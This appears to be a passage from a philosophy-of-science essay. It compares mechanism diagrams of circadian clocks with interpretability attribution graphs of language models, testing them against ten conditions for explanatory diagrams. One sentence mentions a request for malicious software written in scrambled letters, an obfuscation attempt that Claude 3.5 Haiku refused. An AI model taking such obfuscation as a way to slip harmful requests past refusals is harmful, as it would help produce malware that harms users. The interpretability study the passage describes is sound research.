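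Relevant detail can also make a diagram worse. Paddock's group rejected its March 2013 drafts partly because they were hard to read, although they showed the proteins the biologists were writing about. Craver and Kaplan can say that other things were not equal, or that the problem was one of communication. Someone who holds the epistemic view would say that the drafts explained less. So the dispute over detail partly depends on the earlier dispute over what explanations are.

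This is a reason not to look for one right amount of detail in a diagram. Biologists can use the ring of repressions for one question and the full diagram of genes and proteins for another, as long as they can say how the marks in one correspond to the marks in the other. Otherwise, they couldn't use a finding about a particular protein to test the ring.

### Where mechanistic explanation may stop

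Chirimuuta's example also raises the question of whether some explanations in biology are not mechanistic at all. The mechanists' accounts rest on a limited range of cases. Levy and Bechtel note in *Towards Mechanism 2.0* that selected examples, mostly from cell and molecular biology and neuroscience, motivated these accounts.

Ross (2024), in *Explanation in Biology*, discusses several kinds of mathematical explanation that don't cite causes. One kind depends on topology, the pattern of connections in a system. An example from outside biology is Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four areas of land and nobody could cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. Each time walkers pass through an area, they use two bridges, one to enter and one to leave. Only the areas where they start and finish can therefore have an odd number of bridges, but in Königsberg all four did. A drawing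 of four dots and seven lines explains why the walk is impossible. The dots and lines correspond to real places and bridges, but the drawing doesn't show any part doing anything.

Michael Silberstein argues that explanations of the brain often depend on the organization of whole networks, and that many different arrangements of cells could have the same organization. As Hochstein reports, he thinks this leaves mechanists with a dilemma. An account that requires decomposing a system into localized parts doesn't fit much of neuroscience, but without that requirement almost anything counts as a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a mechanism's parts may be spread out, but denies that this makes the concept of a mechanism trivial. It lists many things that are not mechanisms, including correlations, mathematical proofs and mere sequences, such as Wednesday following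 Tuesday.

The other criticisms are more moderate. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward finds it plausible that many biological systems require explanations that are less mechanical than the standard examples. Ross argues that biologists use "mechanism" mainly for systems they describe in fine causal detail and compare to machines, and that they use other causal concepts, such as "pathway", for other systems. In *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, Glennan (2025) replies that the world can consist of mechanisms even if scientists explain it with several kinds of concept and model.

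A related dispute concerns functional analysis, which breaks an ability down into simpler tasks without specifying what performs them. For example, it divides memory into encoding, storage and retrieval. In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that such analyses are mechanism sketches. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees that leaving out structure isn't enough to make functional analysis a different kind of explanation. But it might still be a different kind if what counts as a task doesn't depend on the mechanism that performs it.

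An essay by Burnston on the scope and limits of mechanistic explanation describes Bechtel's view as "integrative" pluralism, according to a notice from KLI, an Austrian research institute (*Biological Theory's June issue is out*, 2026). On this view, different models contribute different resources to explaining the same system. This fits the way circadian researchers use diagrams and equations together.

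These criticisms limit where the conditions for a mechanism diagram apply, but they don't remove them. The Königsberg drawing explains why no walk can cross every bridge exactly once without showing parts and operations, but a drawing meant to show how a clock works must show both.

### The conditions for an explanatory diagram

Philosophers of biology have not agreed on a single list of requirements. Taken together, their work suggests ten conditions for a mechanism diagram.

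1. Readers can tell which phenomenon the diagram explains. Bechtel and Abrahamsen treat characterizing the phenomenon as one of the main uses of diagrams, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon.
2. Readers can tell what each kind of mark means and whether its position matters. This follows from Perini's account of how diagrams carry content.
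3. The diagram shows something of how the mechanism works inside and doesn't just redescribe the phenomenon. Craver and Darden call the failure to do this superficiality. *In dispute:* Chirimuuta and Ross hold that some explanations in biology don't describe mechanisms.
4. Its shapes correspond to parts or features of the mechanism, and its arrows to causal relations. This is Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, extended to diagrams. *In dispute:* Povich thinks that carrying information about the mechanism is enough.
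5. The mechanism it shows is the actual one, within the limits of idealization. Craver states this standard. *In dispute:* both sides want explanations to be accurate, but Bechtel and Abrahamsen count an incorrect explanation as an explanation and Craver does not.
6. Each stage leads to the next, and any gaps are visible. Machamer, Darden and Craver require continuity of a complete description, and Craver warns against filler terms that hide gaps.
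7. It leaves out whatever makes no difference to the phenomenon. Craver requires this. *In dispute:* Craver and Kaplan hold that more relevant detail is better, other things being equal, while Levy and Bechtel hold that leaving out the specifics of parts can reveal how their organization works. Nobody has a generally accepted test of relevance.
8. The parts, working together as drawn, would produce the phenomenon. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that when people can't check this in their heads, they need a computational model.
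9. A reader with the right background can understand it and work out what would happen if a part changed. The encyclopedia entry lists intelligibility as a norm. *In dispute:* on the epistemic view this is part of explaining, and on the ontic view it is part of communicating an explanation.
10. It applies to a type of mechanism and not just to one instance. Wright and van Eck count generality among the norms that good scientific explanations routinely satisfy. *In dispute:* Craver allows that a correct explanation may concern a single event, such as one car crash.

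## Drawing the circuits of a neural network

Biologists needed decades to find the parts of the circadian clock. Unlike those biologists, researchers who study neural networks can read every weight and activation exactly and change any of them. But a drawing of every weight in a large network would be useless, so they have to decide what to draw as a part, and they disagree about it.

From 2020 to 2022, researchers mostly drew circuits by hand, one behaviour at a time. An early diagram of an image-recognition network shows detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels feeding into a detector for cars. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method that computes much of the diagram, which is called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025)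 applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

### From a prompt to the next word

A language model takes in text (the prompt) as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer of the network adds to this list. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within a single list, using thousands of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities.

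In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the phenomenon to explain is that a small research model with 18 layers continues the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", which it treats as one token. The researchers made the group up, so the model had probably never seen the acronym.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for parts to draw other than the model's neurons, because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A famous one in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

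### Building a substitute

A cross-layer transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce the output of the original network's MLP layers while keeping only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. A feature that is rarely active is more likely to stand for something a person can recognize. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

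The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, with about 235 active. Their average errors in copying the original are about 11.5 and 21.7 per cent respectively. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with the features, the substitute's top prediction for the next token matched the original's half the time. They tested it only on tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which left out the easiest ones.

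To study a particular prompt, they close this gap by calculating how far the features' output differs from the original model's at each layer and token, then adding the difference back. If an MLP layer adds 10 to some number and the features add only 7, the correction is 3. They also hold the attention layers fixed, so that information moves between tokens exactly as it did in the original model on that prompt.

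The corrected substitute then produces the same output as the original. The corrections would produce this match whatever the features were, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a graph as a hypothesis to test by intervening in the original model.

### Computing the arrows

An attribution graph has four kinds of node, joined by arrows, which researchers call edges.

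| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Token node | A token in the prompt |
| Feature node | A feature that is active at one token |
| Error node | The correction at one layer and one token |
| Output node | A likely next token |
| Edge | The direct effect of one node on another, for this prompt |

The strength of an edge from a feature is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the feature's activation and *w* is how much each unit of that activation adds to the next node's input. Suppose one feature has an activation of 4 and a *w* of 0.5, and another has an activation of 3 and a *w* of −0.2. The first contributes 2 and the second −0.6. If they are the only sources, the next node's total input is 1.4. If that node is a feature, it becomes active when its total input passes its threshold. The contributions can simply be added because the attention layers are fixed and the features have replaced the MLP layers,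 where most of the complicated arithmetic happens.

These edges are more exact than the arrows in most biological diagrams. Goodwin's diagram, for example, didn't show how steep the repression was. But the numbers on an attribution graph hold for only one prompt. Another acronym would activate other features and move information differently between tokens, so researchers would have to compute a new graph. A single attribution graph therefore doesn't meet the last of the ten conditions for an explanatory diagram, that it should apply to a type of mechanism.

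Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tried to map connections that hold for every prompt. They ran into interference, where two features that are never active together still have a large weight between them that has no effect on what the model does. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. The map became readable when they kept only the features active in adding two numbers below 100, and most of the remaining connections made arithmetical sense.

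The edges in a graph always lead from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later token back to an earlier one, so the graph can't contain a feedback loop. This makes it easier to follow than a diagram of a clock, because a reader can go straight from the prompt to the answer. There is still a loop outside the graph, since the model adds each new token to the text and runs again, but a graph covers only one of these runs.

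### Deciding what to leave out

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To choose which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output through all the paths that lead there. Here is an invented graph with one token, one error node and two features, P and Q:

```
token --2--> P --3--> output
error --2--> P
token --5--> Q --(-1)--> output
```

1. Ignore the minus sign and turn the edges into each node into shares. The output gets 3/4 of its input from P and 1/4 from Q. P gets half from the token and half from the error node, and Q gets everything from the token.
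2. Multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths. The token's influence is ¾ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = 0.625, and the error node's is ¾ × ½ = 0.375.

For a real graph, a computer puts the shares in a matrix A and calculates A + A² + A³ + …, where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on.

The calculation also measures how much of the answer the features account for. In the invented graph, 62.5 per cent of the influence comes from the prompt and the rest from an unexplained correction. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the prompt's share is 61 per cent. It drops to 37 per cent with a simpler kind of transcoder, whose features can add only to their own layer's output.

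The usual settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This leaves roughly one node in ten and one edge in 500. For another invented acronym, the usual setting left 55 nodes, a looser one 236 and a stricter one 27.

Mechanists have no agreed test of which details are relevant. Here a computer applies one automatically, but that doesn't settle which details matter, because Ameisen and colleagues chose the cut-offs by hand and call them arbitrary. They also leave some features out of their published figures because they find them dull, even though the model needs them. A graph about addition, for example, omits the features for "this is a math problem" for much the same reason that clock diagrams omit the mitochondria.

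### Labelling and grouping by hand

A pruned graph still shows only numbered features, so the researchers have to work out what each one stands for. They look at passages in which the feature is active, the tokens it makes more likely, and the features it connects to. Features in early layers that respond to a particular word and features in late layers that promote one are the easiest to label. Features in the middle layers are usually more abstract.

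The researchers then combine features into groups called supernodes. Three features in the acronym graph are active on "Digital", for instance, and respond to the word in different contexts or with different capitals. For this prompt all that matters is that the word starts with D, so they count as one. In simplified form, the finished diagram looks like this:

```
Digital   ---> D in first place  ---+
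Analytics ---> A in second place ---+--> "say DAG" ---> DAG
Group     ---> G in third place  ---+
```

The label "say DAG" means that the group's features make the output "DAG" more likely. The sketch omits other groups that represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already written.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. A supernode's contents depend on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. In a graph of how the model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, the group for Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They included it because it contributes to the answer on this prompt. The choice is defensible, but a reader who sees only the group's label would not guess that the group contains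 such a feature.

Labels can also be wrong or too broad. When the researchers checked the features used in addition against every possible sum, they found many labelling mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. In another check, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so a node labelled "say during" would represent something narrower than its label.

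Position on the page is mostly a matter of convenience. The prompt is at the bottom of the acronym diagram and the answer is at the top, but in the figures that show interventions, a node's position doesn't indicate which token it belongs to unless noted.

### Gaps with and without a mark

An error node has edges going out and none coming in. It resembles the question marks in the 1990 diagram of the fly clock, but the biologists put those where they knew they were ignorant, while error nodes appear wherever the features don't fully reproduce the model's computation. Each error node has a measure of how much it matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused one request for malicious software written with scrambled letters. The graph clearly showed that nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

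The graph doesn't mark other gaps. Because the method takes the movement of information between tokens as given, it can't explain why the information moved. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model supplies "Sally". The graph correctly shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it omits the interesting step, in which attention selects the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. Similarly, when the model chose 1945 from three dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model had tagged that option as correct, but not how.

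The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when they are part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. It answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those "can't answer" features are suppressed.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases that worked. Other researchers can now make their own graphs for models with public weights, using software that Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) works on the attention gap by replacing both the attention layers and the MLP layers of GPT-2, a small older model. One set of features describes the token that receives information and another describes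 the tokens the information might come from, so in principle a diagram could show why information moved.

### Philosophers on networks as mechanisms

Several philosophers have applied the mechanist account to this research. In 2024 Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued that much work on explaining AI divides a system into small problems and never shows how the whole works. They recommend the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences, partly because they think safety requires understanding the whole system.

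The same year, Marcin Rabiza described how to explain a network by decomposition, localization (finding which part performs which operation) and recomposition. Candidate parts include neurons, layers, circuits and patterns of activation. Attribution graphs fit this scheme fairly well. Training the transcoder decomposes the network, labelling the features localizes the operations, and drawing the edges puts the parts back together. But the recomposition is weaker than it looks, because the corrections guarantee the right output.

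Rabiza also answers an objection to calling networks mechanisms. A simple argument for doing so is that a running network meets the minimal definition of a mechanism, since its components affect one another and changing them changes what the network produces. The definition leaves open which components to choose.

In 2025 Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defined the field of mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it seeks. These are model-level (about the network itself), ontic (about things that exist in it), causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. The ontic requirement is hard for attribution graphs to meet because their features belong to the substitute. A graph explains Claude only if those features correspond to something in Claude.

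Iwan Williams and colleagues also argued in 2025 that the field needs philosophers to examine its assumptions and concepts, using three of its open problems as examples. None of these four works is about diagrams, so anyone who wants standards for network diagrams has to infer them from the studies of biology.

Two big laboratories have meanwhile become less interested in the complete understanding that Kästner and Crook recommend. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team there had mainly aimed to decompose models fully into parts that people can interpret, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with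 safety within 18 months.

### Features or neurons as the parts

The choice of parts is the hardest problem in drawing these diagrams, and in the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that the field had chosen badly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, defended using the model's own neurons that October. Cammarata had earlier helped make the case against doing so. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which an image network seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, and this finding introduced the idea of superposition. He now thinks they misread the circuit, because nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons.

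Earlier evidence strongly suggested that most neurons could not be interpreted. In a 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons. From preliminary checks of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

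These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". He describes this as a single job that grew branches. That describes the neuron's development well, but someone who labelled its node "iy" would still misread a graph in which the neuron responded to "do it yourself".

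Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide firmer evidence from another model in the same family. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in its main MLP units on each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a description as vague as "geography" might be enough to pass the test. They also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

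Part of the disagreement comes from judging neurons only by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also examines what neurons contribute. One neuron in the model Llama 3.1 responds to questions on two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. The connection is that the neuron promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Knowing what a part does helps to identify it here, as it did with the Golgi apparatus, which biologists had doubts about until they learned its function.

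Shone and Dunlap used a technique called the J-lens to interpret the outputs of neurons. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Facts are usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise distorts the averages behind the J-lens and describe an improved version, which could change the 1 per cent figure.

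Neurons can also serve as the parts in circuit tracing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse as the features from sparse autoencoders, another kind of trained decomposition, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. The year before, Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features did better than neurons on all their measures, but they also expected graphs of plain neurons to be useful. The two findings are compatible because they compare neurons with different kinds of feature.

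Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the neurons, where superposition would cause too much interference. If she is right, neurons could be sound parts even though the lists of numbers that connect them still need untangling.

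Neurons meet Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement more easily than features do, because a neuron is certainly a component of the model, while a feature may exist only in the substitute. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer shows a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version shows only features from the first layer. The shorter diagram is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original model contains that chain, the shorter diagram misrepresents how the model works.

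Like the equal cubes sawn from a cistern, neurons don't belong in a mechanistic explanation just because they are real. They must also perform operations that help to explain the output, and there is some practical evidence that they do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that boosting selected neurons changes a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

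Drawing neurons would not make the diagrams small. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the 2.9 per cent rise in error that Tigges and colleagues had found. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needs a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest does (21.5 per cent against 37.9 per cent), but about twenty times as many neurons. Not all of them would matter to a given answer, so pruning would remove many. Researchers would still have to group and name the rest, as they do with features.

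## Testing a neural network diagram by the standards used in biology

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". They published an attribution graph of how the model reached that answer, and several later studies have reused the example. The graph is a good test case for the ten conditions for an explanatory diagram because it is simple and Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in the model. The conditions come from work on biology, so the verdicts below are inferences from that work, not conclusions reached by the philosophers or by Lindsey and colleagues.

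### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A person might answer in two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model might do the same before it produces its next token, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence. The finished drawing has six groups of features between the prompt and the answer:

```
 state -----+
            v
 Dallas --> Texas ----------+
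   |                        v
   +------ shortcut ---> say Austin ---> Austin
                            ^
 capital --> say a capital -+
```

The sketch leaves out two arrows, which run from "Texas" and "say a capital" straight to the answer. The graph suggests that Claude uses both a two-step route through "Texas" and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

Each group contains several features. Some features in the "capital" group respond to the English word, and one also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. The "Texas" group includes a feature for the state's law and government. One feature in the "say Austin" group responds to landmarks in central Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues put it in that group because it mainly makes "Austin" more likely on this prompt.

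They then suppressed each group in Claude itself by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

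For their best-known test, the researchers graphed a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude's top answer changed from "Austin", with a probability of 98 per cent, to "Sacramento", with 97 per cent. They did the same with four other places.

| Features that replaced "Texas" | Strength of the new features | Claude's top answer | Probability |
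|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The last three required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places other than US states may fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt.

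### What the graph explains and what its marks mean

Readers should be able to tell which phenomenon a diagram explains, and here they can do so only in part. The graph covers one output for one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. But the drawing doesn't show which other cities or wordings the mechanism applies to, and many readers will take it to explain more than the researchers claim, such as how Claude gets from any city to the capital of its state.

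Circadian researchers plotted a rhythm before they tried to explain it. The counterpart here would be a table of cities with the model's answer for each. *MicroLens* (2026) describes such a set of answers from another model, Google's Gemma-3-4B. Most of Gemma's wrong answers name the state instead of its capital, such as "Florida" instead of "Tallahassee" for Tampa. These errors are also part of the phenomenon to be explained, and we would expect them from a model that finds the state first.

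The marks have fixed meanings within this graph, but not from one graph to the next. In the simplified drawing, every arrow means that one group of features strongly affects another, but the boxes have two kinds of label, distinguished only by the word "say". "Texas" describes what the features respond to, and "say Austin" describes what they promote. The feature for Texas law contributes in this graph because it concerns Texas, but in the graph for a prompt about legislation, it might contribute because it concerns law.

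The graph shows some of what happens inside the mechanism. It includes "Texas", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so it does more than redescribe what Claude did.

However, the labels name roles more than operations. "Say Austin" describes what a group achieves, much as "regulates" does in "PER regulates *per*". Researchers can replace the label with details, since each feature in the group adds a known amount to the score for "Austin", so it isn't an empty filler term. But every arrow in the graph stands for this same operation, adding to or subtracting from the next node's input. The graph therefore shows that "Texas" and "say a capital" together lead to "Austin", but not how Claude finds a state's capital, which is encoded in the weights behind the arrows.

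### Whether Claude really works this way

The boxes should correspond to parts of Claude, and the arrows to causal relations between them. This correspondence needs evidence because the features belong to a substitute model that only approximates Claude. To test how well their graphs match the original models, Ameisen and colleagues calculated from the graphs how strongly one feature influences another, then switched off the first feature in the model and measured the change in the second. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked all the feature pairs in the same order.

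The researchers also made the same changes to the substitute model and the original model and compared the results. These were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable about short connections than about longer chains like the route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The Texas swap tests the end of that chain in Claude itself. It is also better evidence than suppressing a group, because suppression can show that a model needs the group without showing that the group carries information about the answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) demonstrates this with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which answered questions about capitals by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing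 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on other questions about capitals barely changed the preference. The model needed these neurons to be on, but their values were nearly the same on every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

The Texas features pass this stricter test. General damage to Claude would not have produced "Sacramento", "Atlanta" and "Victoria", each in response to the matching features. This is strong evidence that Claude can use a representation of a state to find its capital, and that the Texas features represent the state on this prompt. The graph therefore probably shows the actual mechanism for the main route.

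The evidence for the shortcut is weaker. During the swap, the Dallas features were still active and could still have promoted "Austin", yet "Sacramento" was much more probable. We can't infer from this how much the shortcut normally contributes, because the California features were at double strength and the Texas features were below zero. The shortcut could also come partly from the substitute, which is trained to keep few features active and so might connect "Dallas" directly to a late layer when Claude takes several steps to get there.

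The interventions had the effects a reader of the graph would expect, but they didn't test the graph's numbers. Some of the agreement was also guaranteed. When Lindsey and colleagues change a group, they fix the activations up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer must match the graph's direct arrows. They therefore give most weight to Claude's final output. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect.

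### Gaps and omissions

A diagram should have no hidden gaps, but this one has at least one. The detailed graph has error nodes, but the simplified drawing omits them. Neither version explains, or marks as unexplained, the step in which attention moves information about Dallas or Texas to the word "is", where Claude has to answer.

*MicroLens* locates this step in Gemma-3-4B. The state, Texas, is readable at the token "Dallas" from layer 7, and by layer 25 the model has copied it to "is". Swapping Texas for California at "Dallas" made Gemma answer "Sacramento", and swaps of this kind worked until the model had copied the state. A diagram of Gemma could therefore show where the state goes and roughly when, but it wouldn't explain the copying.

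A diagram should also leave out whatever makes no difference to the phenomenon. Craver and Kaplan advise stating the question as a contrast, but the Dallas graph doesn't come with one. Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that makes Claude less likely to say "Austin" just when it is about to. They suspect that features like this regulate Claude's confidence. The simplified drawing omits the feature, which is right if the question is why Claude says "Austin" and not "Sacramento", but may be a mistake if the question is why the probability is 98 per cent and not higher.

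### Getting from the graph to "Austin"

The parts of a diagram should produce the phenomenon when they work together as drawn. The Dallas graph doesn't meet this condition without Claude itself. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody can compute a model's output from a different kind of attribution graph alone. A graph records how strongly one node influenced another, but not the rule that relates them.

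Anthropic's graphs are slightly better in this respect, because the arrows into a node add up to its input and a reader can check the sum. Suppose a Texas feature receives 4 from a Dallas feature and 1 from a "state" feature, for a total of 5. These numbers come from running Claude on this prompt, and they don't show the effects of a change. If the Dallas feature were half as active, the total would fall to 3. The arrows don't show whether the Texas feature would then stay on at a lower level, as it would with a threshold of 2, or switch off and contribute nothing to "Austin", as it would with a threshold of 3.5.

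Anyone with the equations and constants from Goldbeter's model of the fly clock can simulate the clock on a computer. An attribution graph is more like a record of how much of the protein PER moved along each arrow in the clock's diagram at noon on one day.

The simplified drawing has no numbers, yet most people who look at it will predict "Austin" because they already know the capital of Texas. If the boxes referred to an invented country, readers could get the answer only from a label that states it, like "say Austin" in this drawing.

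Still, the drawing does well on the requirement that a reader can work out what would happen if a part changed. Somebody who understands it can predict that replacing Texas with Georgia will produce "Atlanta". The detailed graph is much harder to use. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a pass over the Dallas graph that involved printing activations and annotating them by hand for several days. The paper that followed, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), proposes a way to group features with less manual work.

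These are impressions of how readable the graph is. A proper test would resemble Hegarty's experiments with pulleys. Researchers could show some people a graph and others only the prompt, then ask both groups what the model would do after a given change. The Dallas prompt would be a poor choice, because people who had seen only the prompt would often guess correctly. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to score each graph from 1 to 10 on five kinds of interestingness, including whether it contains a hidden intermediate concept such as Texas. A graph could score highly on these without helping anyone predict what the model would do.

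### One prompt or a class of prompts

A diagram should apply to a type of mechanism, and a graph for one prompt doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues did take a step towards a schema, since the Oakland graph had the same layout, with "California" and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding places. The schema would be:

city → state, then state + "capital" → the state's capital

Other researchers have since looked for this pattern in more cases. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for 50 questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, treating neurons as the parts, and sorted the key neurons for Texas into six groups. *MicroLens* covers 25 US questions that Gemma answers correctly. Its swaps between 40 pairs of these questions usually produced the new state's capital.

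The schema did not extend to cities elsewhere in the world. In 77 per cent of those cases, the capital was readable in Gemma no later than the country, as we would expect if the model had memorized which capital goes with which city. A reader who generalized from Dallas to Zurich would probably be wrong about Gemma, and could not have discovered this from a single graph, however accurate.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) suggests why such schemas are hard to find. Circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP layers, vary little between examples of a task, but they also vary little between unrelated tasks. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) likewise notes that a circuit can change substantially when researchers substitute equivalent examples.

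A useful schema may need parts of intermediate size, like the groups in the Dallas drawing. Ueda's group did something similar when they redrew the mammalian clock around three kinds of DNA site, each found on several genes. But they grouped genes by whether each had a certain sequence, whereas Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by judgement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping features by hand makes it difficult to study how well a mechanism generalizes, because different features in a group may be active on different prompts.

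The Dallas prompt is also a favourable case, because it is one of the roughly quarter of prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from the graphs.

### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

Even a diagram that passes the usual tests may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, was 1. There is more than one way to compute this:

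- Work out "A or B" and "A and B", and output 1 if the first is true and the second is false.
- Work out "A without B" and "B without A", and output 1 if either is true.

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The algorithms give the same outputs for all four possible inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. Both matched the network perfectly, even when the researchers changed the intermediate values. They also found many different parts of the network that each reproduced its behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of the same part.

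One part can have two interpretations. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0 when inputs A and B are both off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. It computes "A or B" if we count any activation above 0.25 as "true", but "A and B" if we raise the threshold to 0.75.

Biologists also use several diagrams of one mechanism, such as the full mammalian clock and the ring of three repressions, but these are compatible because the ring is a simplified version of the full clock. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but describe different computations or put the same computation in different places.

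*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem seems to persist beyond small networks, in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It is not yet known whether it also affects circuits made of features, like the Dallas graph. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a researcher could reasonably make either way and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable, so they weren't just different drawings of the same thing.

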